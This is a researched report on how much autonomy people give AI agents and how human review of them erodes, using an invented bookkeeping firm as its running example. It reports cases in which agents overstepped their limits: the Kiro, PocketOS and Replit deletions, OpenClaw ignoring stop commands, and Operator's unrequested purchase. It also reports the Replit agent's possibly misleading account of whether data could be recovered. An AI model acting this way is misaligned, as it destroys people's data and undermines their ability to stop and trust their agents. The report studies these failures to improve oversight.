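Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, looked at how much freedom people give agents and whether this changes with experience. It analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Claude models running inside other companies' software.

New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that the share passes 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

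Users may oversee the agent less as they gain experience. Experienced users are twice as likely as new ones to run a session in which nobody approves anything, and an action may be finished before they notice it. Or they may supervise the agent differently. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions, interrupting is her main way of stopping the agent. Experienced users interrupt more often than new ones, which suggests that at least some of them are watching.

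The percentages can't show which reading is right, because they measure how often users interrupt the agent, not how many mistakes they fail to stop. An interruption over an ugly layout counts toward the 9% just as much as one that prevents the loss of a database.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, says the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting it to their taste as they got to know it. There may also be a selection effect, since people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have been more relaxed from the start.

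There is also other evidence that programmers monitor their agents. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result at the end. These answers are self-reported, and 13 of the 18 people interviewed worked in firms with more than 500 staff.

Monitoring may also miss the most severe failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gave 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents depart from users' expectations. Participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. If they were right, people mostly interrupt agents over milder problems.

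Anthropic's users were mostly programmers, who have advantages that a bookkeeping firm lacks. They are often at their computers while the agent works, and they keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo many mistakes. The firm's owner is on the phone while the reminders go out, and he can't take back an email that a debtor has read. Programmers are also wary of giving an agent the access that an office assistant starts with. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

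### When authority spreads beyond its purpose

An agent can also gain power without anyone raising its autonomy, if a permission given for one job still applies during the next. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this and other failures in two public collections of reported AI incidents. They searched 3,754 records and kept 695 in which something went wrong between a working agent and the people using or encountering it. They use "agent" broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. They sorted the incidents into twelve kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several.

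In 44 of the 695 incidents, authority that someone had granted for one purpose extended to other purposes. The agent led the work in 28 of these, and a person was involved at each step in the other 16. In a separate and much larger group of 261 incidents, an agent went beyond what its user had asked for in a single task. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

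These counts cover only cases that people reported and the collections recorded, so they don't show how often such failures happen. A reminder sent to the wrong debtor almost certainly doesn't make the news the way a deleted database does. The 28 and the 16 also can't show that autonomy makes the problem more likely, because nobody knows how many agents worked at each level without incident. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference.

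An incident at Amazon shows how a person's authority can pass to an assistant. In December 2025 an engineer at the company's cloud business assigned a bug to its coding agent, Kiro. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. The approval rule failed because the system treated the agent as the engineer, and few small firms have such a rule.

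In a small firm, one shared login can let an AI agent bypass approval rules. If the IT supplier connects a bookkeeping firm's agent through the owner's account, the agent can approve payments over £5,000 even when the firm's rule is that only the owner may do so.

People may also find that they can't stop an agent they are watching. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She saw an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting her Gmail inbox. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it carried on. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

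### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. It appears to be a small but technical company. PocketOS lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Soon afterwards, its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X as lifeof_jer.

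A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a problem with a login credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the equivalent of a disk, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, and The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he had no idea it also gave full authority over the account, including deletion, and that Railway gave no warning when his company created it.

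With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database in nine seconds. According to the copy of Crane's post on Readwise, Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this shouldn't be possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still described the data as lost.

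His customers had done nothing to cause this and had not dealt with the agent. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the outage effectively halted business for some of them. Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe* says that they temporarily lost recent reservations and customer records. Without recent bookings, a rental desk can't easily tell who is due to collect a car. The Particle News article adds that PocketOS staff pieced the data together from payment receipts and email logs.

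Railway eventually recovered everything. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms the main points of Crane's account. The token was long-lived and stored on disk, and Railway's system treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program. It has since extended this window to programs. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* adds that Railway is also reassessing how narrowly customers can limit a token.

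When asked to explain the deletion, the agent gave a reply that included the line "I violated every principle I was given." This is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question. But it does suggest that written instructions don't reliably restrain an agent. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is one request among others, which the agent may or may not follow. An access token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent had read.

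The accounts don't show PocketOS gradually loosening its settings, so the case is weak evidence that firms move step by step from taking an assistant's suggestions to letting it run on a schedule. It illustrates the gap between permission and authorisation much better. Crane had authorised a job on a test system, but the token also permitted destroying the live one. PocketOS had programmers and still didn't know what its token could do. The bookkeeping firm's owner, who has never seen a token, would have to rely on his IT supplier to know.

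### Whether people regret errors or overstepped authority

*Assistant or Actor?* tested what bothers people when an agent acts for them. Twenty students each spent 25 to 30 minutes using OpenClaw for five tasks. The agent found a payment deadline in a folder, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned two days of work, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

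| Task | How well it succeeded | Trust | Wish that it would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the message itself was adequate or good. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without a final go-ahead, even if it did the job competently. Some students felt it over much smaller actions. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file when they had only expected to read it.

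High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment could lower a student's grade, but the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before handing it in. The email had already gone to someone else and couldn't be recalled. It was the only task that combined these two features, so the study can't separate their effects.

The paper's conclusion that students' regret came from the agent overstepping its authority, not from its errors, is mostly convincing. But students thought the email was the task the agent did worst, so some of their regret may have been about the wording. A cleaner test would have the agent send a flawless email without asking in one group and a clumsy one after approval in another.

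Whether the agent overstepped is also debatable. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the message. The wording of the request gave the agent authority to send it, but the student evidently took "send it" to mean "get it ready, and I'll have a last look". A clerk at the bookkeeping firm who is told to send a letter might well show it to the owner first because she knows him, but an agent will do so only if its settings or instructions require it.

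The documents were fictional and the email account was a test account, so no real professor received a mistaken email. The students all studied computer science and were new to agents like this one. Their wish to approve each email is what one would expect from the owner of the bookkeeping firm in his first weeks, when he was still reading every reminder. A single session can't show whether they would have kept asking for a preview after sixty good emails.

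## How human review thins out

The assistant at the invented bookkeeping firm also drafts replies to clients who ask what they owe. In its first weeks, one bookkeeper checked every draft against the client's records before sending it. Six months later, she glances at the first line and sends it. Nobody told her to stop checking, though she may be right to skip the check for some of these drafts.

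### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing when p × L × d is greater than c. Here p is the chance that the draft contains an error, L is the loss the error would cause, d is the chance that the check catches it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of the drafts contain an error, an error costs the firm £200 on average, and a careful reading catches 70% of errors. Reading a draft is then worth 0.02 × £200 × 0.7 = £2.80. If reading a draft takes five minutes and the bookkeeper's time costs £18 an hour, it costs £1.50, so she should read every draft.

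After noticing no errors for a long time, she comes to believe that only 0.5% of the drafts are wrong. Reading one now seems worth 70p, so she stops. With these figures, reading pays whenever the error rate is above about 1.1%, so she only has to underestimate the true rate by about half to make the wrong choice. Once she stops reading, she no longer collects the evidence that could correct her estimate. If an update doubled the tool's error rate, she would probably hear about it from clients.

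Later she covers for a payroll clerk, and the assistant prepares a change to a client's payroll where a mistake would cost £5,000. She skips the check out of habit, although it would be worth £17.50, nearly twelve times its cost, even if the error rate really is 0.5%.

A firm can use the formula to work out which checks are worth making, but few people do this sum, and they may decide differently. The answer can also differ between the firm and the bookkeeper, because the firm would lose the £200 but the bookkeeper gives up the five minutes.

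### From full reading to a formality

Checking can decline in stages.

| Stage | What the bookkeeper does | What gets past her |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading | Compares each draft with the client's records | Errors she doesn't know enough to recognise |
| Skimming | Reads the first line and the total | A wrong date or rate in the middle |
| Spot checks | Reads one draft in five | Nearly all errors in the other four |
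| Checking when something looks odd | Reads a draft only if a figure or phrase surprises her | Errors that look normal |
| Approval as a formality | Clicks to clear the queue | Almost everything |

These stages are one way to describe the decline, and no study seems to have followed a small firm through them. A person may skip a stage, or go back to full reading for a month after a scare.

Spot checks catch few errors. If a bookkeeper reads one AI draft in five and notices 70% of the errors in it, she catches 14% of all errors. But if she picks the drafts at random, she still learns roughly how often the tool is wrong. She loses that estimate when she starts checking only drafts that look odd. Wrong figures read as smoothly as right ones, so the odd-looking drafts are not necessarily the ones with errors.

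The software records the same click at every stage, so the approval log cannot show the owner how carefully she reads. Surveys have a similar problem. The quarter of owners who told Nationwide that their firm verified AI output before acting on it could have meant anything from reading it in full to glancing at it occasionally.

### Approval fatigue

If a bookkeeper gets 40 AI drafts a week and spends five minutes reading each one, the reading takes three hours and 20 minutes. If 2% of the drafts contain an error, she comes across one about every four hours of reading, and most people would find it hard to stay alert when errors are that rare.

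Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. It is central to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that overseeing an AI agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

One reason is that the user of an agent must judge whether each of its steps is accurate and safe while also trying to get her own task done. The agent produces plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than she can read them. It also repeatedly pauses for her approval, and giving it is the quickest way to finish her task.

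People therefore look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study, which Passi co-wrote, of experienced developers overseeing coding agents. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The owner of the bookkeeping firm would be taking a similar shortcut if he read the agent's summary, "12 reminders sent, all more than 30 days overdue", without opening any of the reminders.

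The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using signals from users, such as whether they approve the output. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a company that counts approvals as success may end up training its system to produce smooth, simplified plans. This loop is a hypothesis, and a small firm could do little about it except choose a different product.

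Mitchell and colleagues don't report measured approval rates, and some of their evidence of fatigue comes from programmers describing their own boredom. Anthropic's test with planted commands is more direct evidence that people miss things, but it doesn't show whether the testers were tired, careless or unable to recognise the danger.

### Loss of skill

Besides getting tired, which rest can cure, a reviewer may forget how to do the work she is reviewing. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises and the less prepared she is to step in when it fails. A payroll clerk who has let the assistant calculate sick pay for two years may no longer remember the rule for part-time staff well enough to spot a wrong figure.

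This lowers d in the formula. If the bookkeeper now catches only 30% of errors instead of 70%, reading a draft is worth £1.20 but still costs £1.50. She would be right to stop reading even if she knew the true error rate was 2%. Correcting her beliefs about the tool would therefore not get her to start checking again, though practice at catching errors might.

Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, as evidence that people lose skill after working with AI. They also cite an experiment that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays. The endoscopy study is more relevant to human review, because reviewers also need to spot abnormalities. However, an observational study cannot easily rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, and bookkeepers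 may lose skill faster or slower than doctors. The essay experiment is weak evidence about review, because reduced connectivity during writing does not show that anyone became worse at finding mistakes.

According to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, the senior British judge Lord Sales thinks that people gradually losing the ability to recognise AI's mistakes is a greater long-term danger than the mistakes themselves.

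One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The difference between searching and authorising seems real, but it does not show that people can't adapt. A firm could, for example, have each clerk calculate a few payslips by hand every month.

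### When the reviewer is also the user

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an AI system should have the expertise to evaluate its output and should not benefit from approving it. A large accounting firm can have a manager review a junior's work. In a small bookkeeping firm, the bookkeeper who asked for the draft usually checks it herself, and approving it lets her finish work sooner.

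A small firm may also lack a second expert. If only one payroll clerk understands the tax rules for construction workers, nobody else can check the work she does with the assistant, or check the assistant's output while she is on holiday.

The problem is worse for work that nobody in the firm understands. Suppose an owner with no lawyer asks a chatbot to draft an employment contract. There is a 2% chance of an error that would cost £5,000, and he would notice one such error in ten. His reading cuts the expected loss from £100 to £90, so he should read the contract, but 90% of the risk remains. A solicitor who would catch 90% of such errors would cut the expected loss by £90 but might charge £300. On these invented figures, hiring her pays only if the chance of an error is above about 6.7%. The owner may be right not to hire her, but he shouldn't think of his own reading as a substitute.

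It is plausible that small firms use AI most where they lack expertise, since there it saves them a professional's fee. The surveys of owners don't establish this, because they measure confidence and general use and don't compare tasks the firm knows well with tasks it doesn't.

Having one person do both jobs also has an advantage. Abdulhamid and colleagues point out that in small businesses the people who use AI often also answer for the quality of what clients receive, which gives them a reason to check it. The Kenyan and Nigerian workers they interviewed said drafting was rarely the hard part. The harder work, which the researchers call "release work", was making a draft defensible before it went to a client. It included checking drafts against the standards of their field, tracing sources when the tool's references failed, and keeping some tasks away from AI. The interviews can't show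 whether this care lasted as the tools became familiar.

### Fabricated legal citations

Courts provide the best-documented examples of people failing to check AI output. A language model asked for legal authorities may invent a case, with a name, a date and a quotation, and a lawyer may cite it in a court filing.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. The total had roughly tripled by 12 October 2026, when the legal software vendor Vaquill put it at 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. The increase could reflect more use of AI, more alert judges or both. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks,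 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries, some only suspected. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or law-firm teams.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn, examined the size of the firms involved. She identified 129 firms and government offices in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025.

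| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 lawyers or more | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

About 90% were therefore solo practices or small firms. This does not show that small firms make more mistakes per filing, because Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many filings each size of firm makes. Small firms may well check less, since they have fewer people to do it. Gatehouse Chambers, a set of barristers, also says that many smaller firms have resorted to free online tools, but it gives no figures to support this opinion. Specialist tools do not remove the problem. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved tools from the legal publisher Westlaw.

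### A fake case at an immigration practice

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) describes one fake citation in detail. TMF Immigration Lawyers had filed an appeal that relied on a case called Horleston, which does not exist. The reference number belonged to an equal pay dispute. The judgment doesn't give the firm's size, but the adviser who drafted the appeal was also responsible for the case.

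When the tribunal asked for an explanation, the adviser blamed human error and said he had definitely not used AI. He said the firm's policy was to use it only for administrative tasks, such as summarising decision letters, and not for legal arguments. After going through his browsing history, he could no longer rule out having used it. His best guess was that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search without realising. When the judges tried similar searches, Google's AI named several different panels of judges who had supposedly decided the case.

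The adviser accepted that he should have checked the citation wherever it came from. He reported himself to two regulators, and the firm told its staff to stop using AI tools. An AI policy had not protected the firm, because he apparently didn't know he was reading AI output.

Checking the citations would have been cheap. Suppose a lookup costs £2 of a lawyer's time and always reveals a nonexistent case, and that filing one costs the firm £5,000. Looking up every citation then saves money on average if more than one in 2,500 is fake. Skipping such a check is hard to explain as a sensible way to save time. Pfefferkorn found that in many of her cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong. Those lawyers had never seen a reason to check AI output, so they hadn't grown tired of checking it. The court cases are therefore better evidence that people skip cheap checks than that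 people check less as they keep using the tools.

### Asking the tool to check itself

Some lawyers went back to an AI tool instead of checking its output themselves. In the first prominent American case, Mata v. Avianca, lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription was limited, a reason many small firms would recognise. When the court questioned the cases, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

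AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a more recent case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed version still either did not appear in the rulings or misrepresented them. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

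In a New York trademark dispute, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them in answer to the court's order to explain the first. Because of the lawyer's conduct, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case.

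A second AI check can still be useful, particularly if it looks up each citation in a database of real cases. It is much less useful if it only asks a model whether the text seems right, because the model may repeat the mistake.

### Most trades have no opposing lawyer

Courts expose these errors because the other side has a reason to look for them, judges look up unfamiliar cases, and many judgments are public. A client who gets a letter from the bookkeeping firm hired the firm partly to avoid checking such things himself. An employee may question a payslip that is too low but is less likely to question one that is slightly too high.

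Even in court, some errors are much easier to find than others. Hicks lists what catches each kind of error, and the bookkeeping firm could make similar errors.

| Error in a legal brief | What catches it | A similar error in bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Looking up the citation | An invoice number that isn't in the ledger |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Careful reading of the case | A real invoice with the wrong VAT treatment |
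| A case that a later court overturned | A service that tracks whether rulings still stand | Last year's tax threshold |
| An argument that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A tax relief that nobody claimed |

The count of court decisions probably best reflects the errors in the first row, because anyone with a database can prove that a case doesn't exist. It is a poor measure of how often AI-assisted briefs contain the last kind of error. In bookkeeping, a missed tax relief could go unnoticed for years.

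### When selective review works better

Sometimes it is better not to read everything. If the assistant's error rate really has fallen to 0.5%, it makes sense for the bookkeeper to stop reading £200 replies and spend the time on something riskier.

Suppose that in one month the assistant prepares 180 replies, where an error costs £200, and 20 payroll changes, where an error costs £5,000, and that 0.5% of each contain an error. The bookkeeper has 100 minutes for checking. If she spends 30 seconds on each item, she might catch 20% of the errors, which saves £136 on average. If she spends five minutes on each payroll change and ignores the replies, she catches 70% of the payroll errors and saves £350 on average. Checking everything would be better only if 30-second checks caught more than about half of all errors.

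Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that people should watch a task more closely if its results are hard to verify or impossible to undo. They borrow the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and ask how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Mitchell and colleagues also treat expert attention as scarce and want to reserve it for decisions that need human judgement. Neither group tested selective review against reading everything, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment in an office.

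Selective review depends on knowing beforehand which items are risky. Payroll changes are easy to identify, but a reply to a client may look routine and still contain advice that costs the client thousands. The firm also has to know that the error rate in the unread items is low, so someone must keep checking a few of them at random. The reviewer also needs enough skill to use the extra time, because five minutes with a payroll change helps little if she has forgotten the rules.

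The sum above also treats errors as independent. An assistant that has the wrong VAT rate may put it in all 180 replies, which would cost the firm £36,000 at £200 each. Reading a handful of the replies would probably reveal such a mistake, so the firm gains much more from the first few it reads than from the rest.

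## How a firm loses track of what its AI tools may do

To decide which of an agent's actions to check, a firm has to know what the agent can do. The owner of the invented bookkeeping firm could rely on memory, ask his staff, read the agent's prompt (the written instructions it works from) or have the IT supplier look up the settings. For the agent that chases unpaid invoices, he could easily get four different answers.

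### Four answers about one agent

| Question | What the software permits | What the owner believes | What staff believe | What the prompt tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May it open the payroll folder? | Yes | No | No | No |
| May it threaten legal action? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| How large a debt may it chase without approval? | Up to £1,000 | Up to £1,000 | Up to £200 | Up to £1,000 |
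| May it offer payment by instalments? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In each row, one answer differs from the other three. The agent can open the payroll folder because the supplier connected the whole shared drive. A bookkeeper added the legal threat to the prompt while the owner was on holiday, and told only her colleagues. The owner raised the limit from £200 to £1,000 without telling anyone, so the staff assume he still reads a reminder about a £700 debt. The administrator ruled out instalments in the agent's first week, and nobody changed the prompt when the firm later decided to allow them.

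The payroll mismatch is the most dangerous because the software lets the agent into a folder that everyone agrees is off limits. It is also the hardest to notice, because too much access doesn't make a task fail. When the agent has too little access, a task fails and someone complains that day, so the firm mostly widens permissions and the agent's access tends to grow.

Even a fairly careful firm can lose track of what its AI tools may do. Suppose that whenever one of the four answers changes, there is a 90% chance that someone updates each of the other three. The chance that all three get updated is then about 73%, and the chance that this happens for ten changes in a row is about 4%. These figures are invented, and a real firm would repair some of the mismatches later, but the table also leaves out any differences in what the eleven members of staff believe.

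### How the answers drift apart

Only the person connecting a tool sees its permission request, and that person may be the supplier or a single bookkeeper. Afterwards it can be hard to tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions or its user misunderstood what she had granted. In their study of agent incidents, Wang and colleagues grouped together cases in which users couldn't tell what an agent could access and cases in which it exceeded its limits. In both, the agent had gone beyond what people understood they had delegated.

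Permissions can also outlast the job they were for. If a bookkeeper connects the agent to a second mailbox in August to settle one dispute, the agent can still read that mailbox in February unless the product sets an end date or she remembers to disconnect it. Copying an app can spread old access further. On the older system of Replit, a platform where people build apps with an AI agent, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both versions used the same database, according to Replit's *Development and production*. Someone who made a copy to experiment safely could have been changing the original's data.

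When people leave, the firm loses their knowledge of why a setting was chosen. If the bookkeeper set up the agent under her own account, closing that account may stop the reminders, which somebody would notice. If the old IT supplier set it up under a shared account, the agent keeps running after the firm changes suppliers. The new supplier finds a connection that nobody can explain and may leave it alone for fear of breaking something. Nobody knows how often this happens. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely give consistent information about what an agent needed approval for, how widely it could act or whether it was running in the background.

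An update can change what the software permits without changing the prompt or anyone's beliefs about what is permitted, as when Anthropic made approval by a second model the default.

The firm can also lose track of who checks the agent. The owner assumes the bookkeepers review the sent reminders because they know the clients, while the bookkeepers assume he does because he set the agent up. The supplier checks only that the agent is running. If two people each caught 70% of errors independently, they would catch 91% between them. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 30%, they catch 51% between them, which is less than the 70% one careful person would catch alone.

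Business leaders disagree about who is responsible for a bad AI-informed decision. In a survey of UK leaders by the research company GWI, 34% said that responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Someone who thinks the provider is responsible has less reason to check the output, though the question was about blame rather than checking, and the article doesn't give the size of the firms.

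### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who want to start software businesses. In July 2025 he used Replit to try "vibe coding", which means describing an app in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. His app used a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates his first blog post about the experiment to 12 July.

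By the eighth day he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes him as still positive overall. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters among his instructions.

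On the ninth day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The test and live versions of the app shared this database, which SaaStr had never suspected, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr also says that Replit's system offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin believed the agent could not delete anything and had instructed it not to, but the software allowed it.

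The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but the data was recoverable. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Both could be partly right if he used Replit's own restore feature.

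Lemkin believed what the agent told him about recovering his data, even though it had just deleted his database against his orders. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the answer may have been a plausible guess. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known what he had since learned.

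The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* is sceptical about the incident. It points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, and says "production" is too grand a word for a pet project built in days. Lemkin also didn't publish his exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how clear his instruction to freeze changes was. However, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

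Within days, Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Masad also announced improvements to rollback and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* now describes saved versions of a project that include its database contents.

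Under Replit's current rules, the agent can't directly modify the live database. For most apps, it can read a copy of the live data. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, changes the agent made to the structure of the test database, such as deleting a column, carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but someone in the habit of clicking "approve" could still lose data.

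### Why an instruction is not a limit

As the PocketOS deletion suggested, an instruction to an agent makes some actions less likely but doesn't prevent them, whereas a technical permission is a limit that other software enforces.

Suppose an agent follows the instruction "do not delete anything" 99.9% of the times it would otherwise delete something. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance that it deletes something at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If repeating the instruction in capitals raised the rate to 99.99%, the chance would fall to about 10%. A firm with one irreplaceable ledger would still be better off removing the agent's ability to delete it.

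The bookkeeping firm's owner can type "Send no reminders this week" into the prompt as a request, but to enforce it he has to switch off sending in the connector. He still needs instructions for the many things a mail program can't check, such as whether a reminder is tactful or rude.

Larger companies also rely on rules they don't enforce technically. LBC reports that in the BlackFog survey of companies with more than 500 staff, more than a third had written rules on what staff must not put into prompts but no technical measures to enforce them. 56% of respondents said agents fell outside their organisation's existing controls.

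### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gradual drift in which people depart from a safety norm, see no disaster follow, and come to regard the departure as normal.

After earlier space shuttle flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before *Challenger* launched, engineers from Morton Thiokol warned that the cold might make the seals fail, but others overruled them. The people who authorised the launch believed it was safe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

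Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms behind such failures. Two are easy to imagine in the bookkeeping firm: pressure to get work done, especially in January, and treating past success as proof of safety. The third, an organisational structure that keeps information from the people who need it, also fits, since the supplier knows the settings and the bookkeepers know the files. The fourth, overseers who lose their independence, fits badly because the firm has no independent overseer.

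Whether normalisation of deviance as a whole fits a firm with no written rule depends on the firm's unwritten ones. If everyone at the bookkeeping firm knows that payroll data stays in the office, a clerk who uploads a salary spreadsheet is departing from a norm. If nothing bad happens and her colleagues follow her example, the deviance has been normalised. The limit on automatic reminders is different because the firm had no view on how large a debt an agent could chase until the owner chose £200. He was entitled to raise that limit, so nobody deviated from a norm. Barkett and colleagues note that industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists. Something similar seems to happen within the firm, where whatever people do becomes the rule.

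A firm that has drifted from a rule can compare its practice with the rule and go back to it. If a firm never had a rule, telling staff to follow the rules does nothing, and a clerk who followed custom can fairly say she broke none. The owner of such a firm has to find out what people do and then decide, for the first time, what he wants.

Lemkin's case fits this pattern only in part. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* quotes his 18 July post, in which he wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He kept using the agent while it broke a rule he had set. But he also kept objecting, so he hadn't come to see the breaches as normal.

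The evidence for the theory comes from workplaces very unlike a small office. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which all have far more written procedures. The paper's own case studies are all famous disasters, so they can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. In a bookkeeping firm, drift may usually do no more harm than annoying a debtor.

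### Whether owners can account for their tools

TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?* reports a Startups.co.uk survey in which a quarter of business leaders struggled to explain AI-generated outputs to stakeholders such as investors, and only 22% could do so "easily". Many of the businesses used AI for financial work, including 37% that automated bill payments with it and 32% that used it for audit and compliance.

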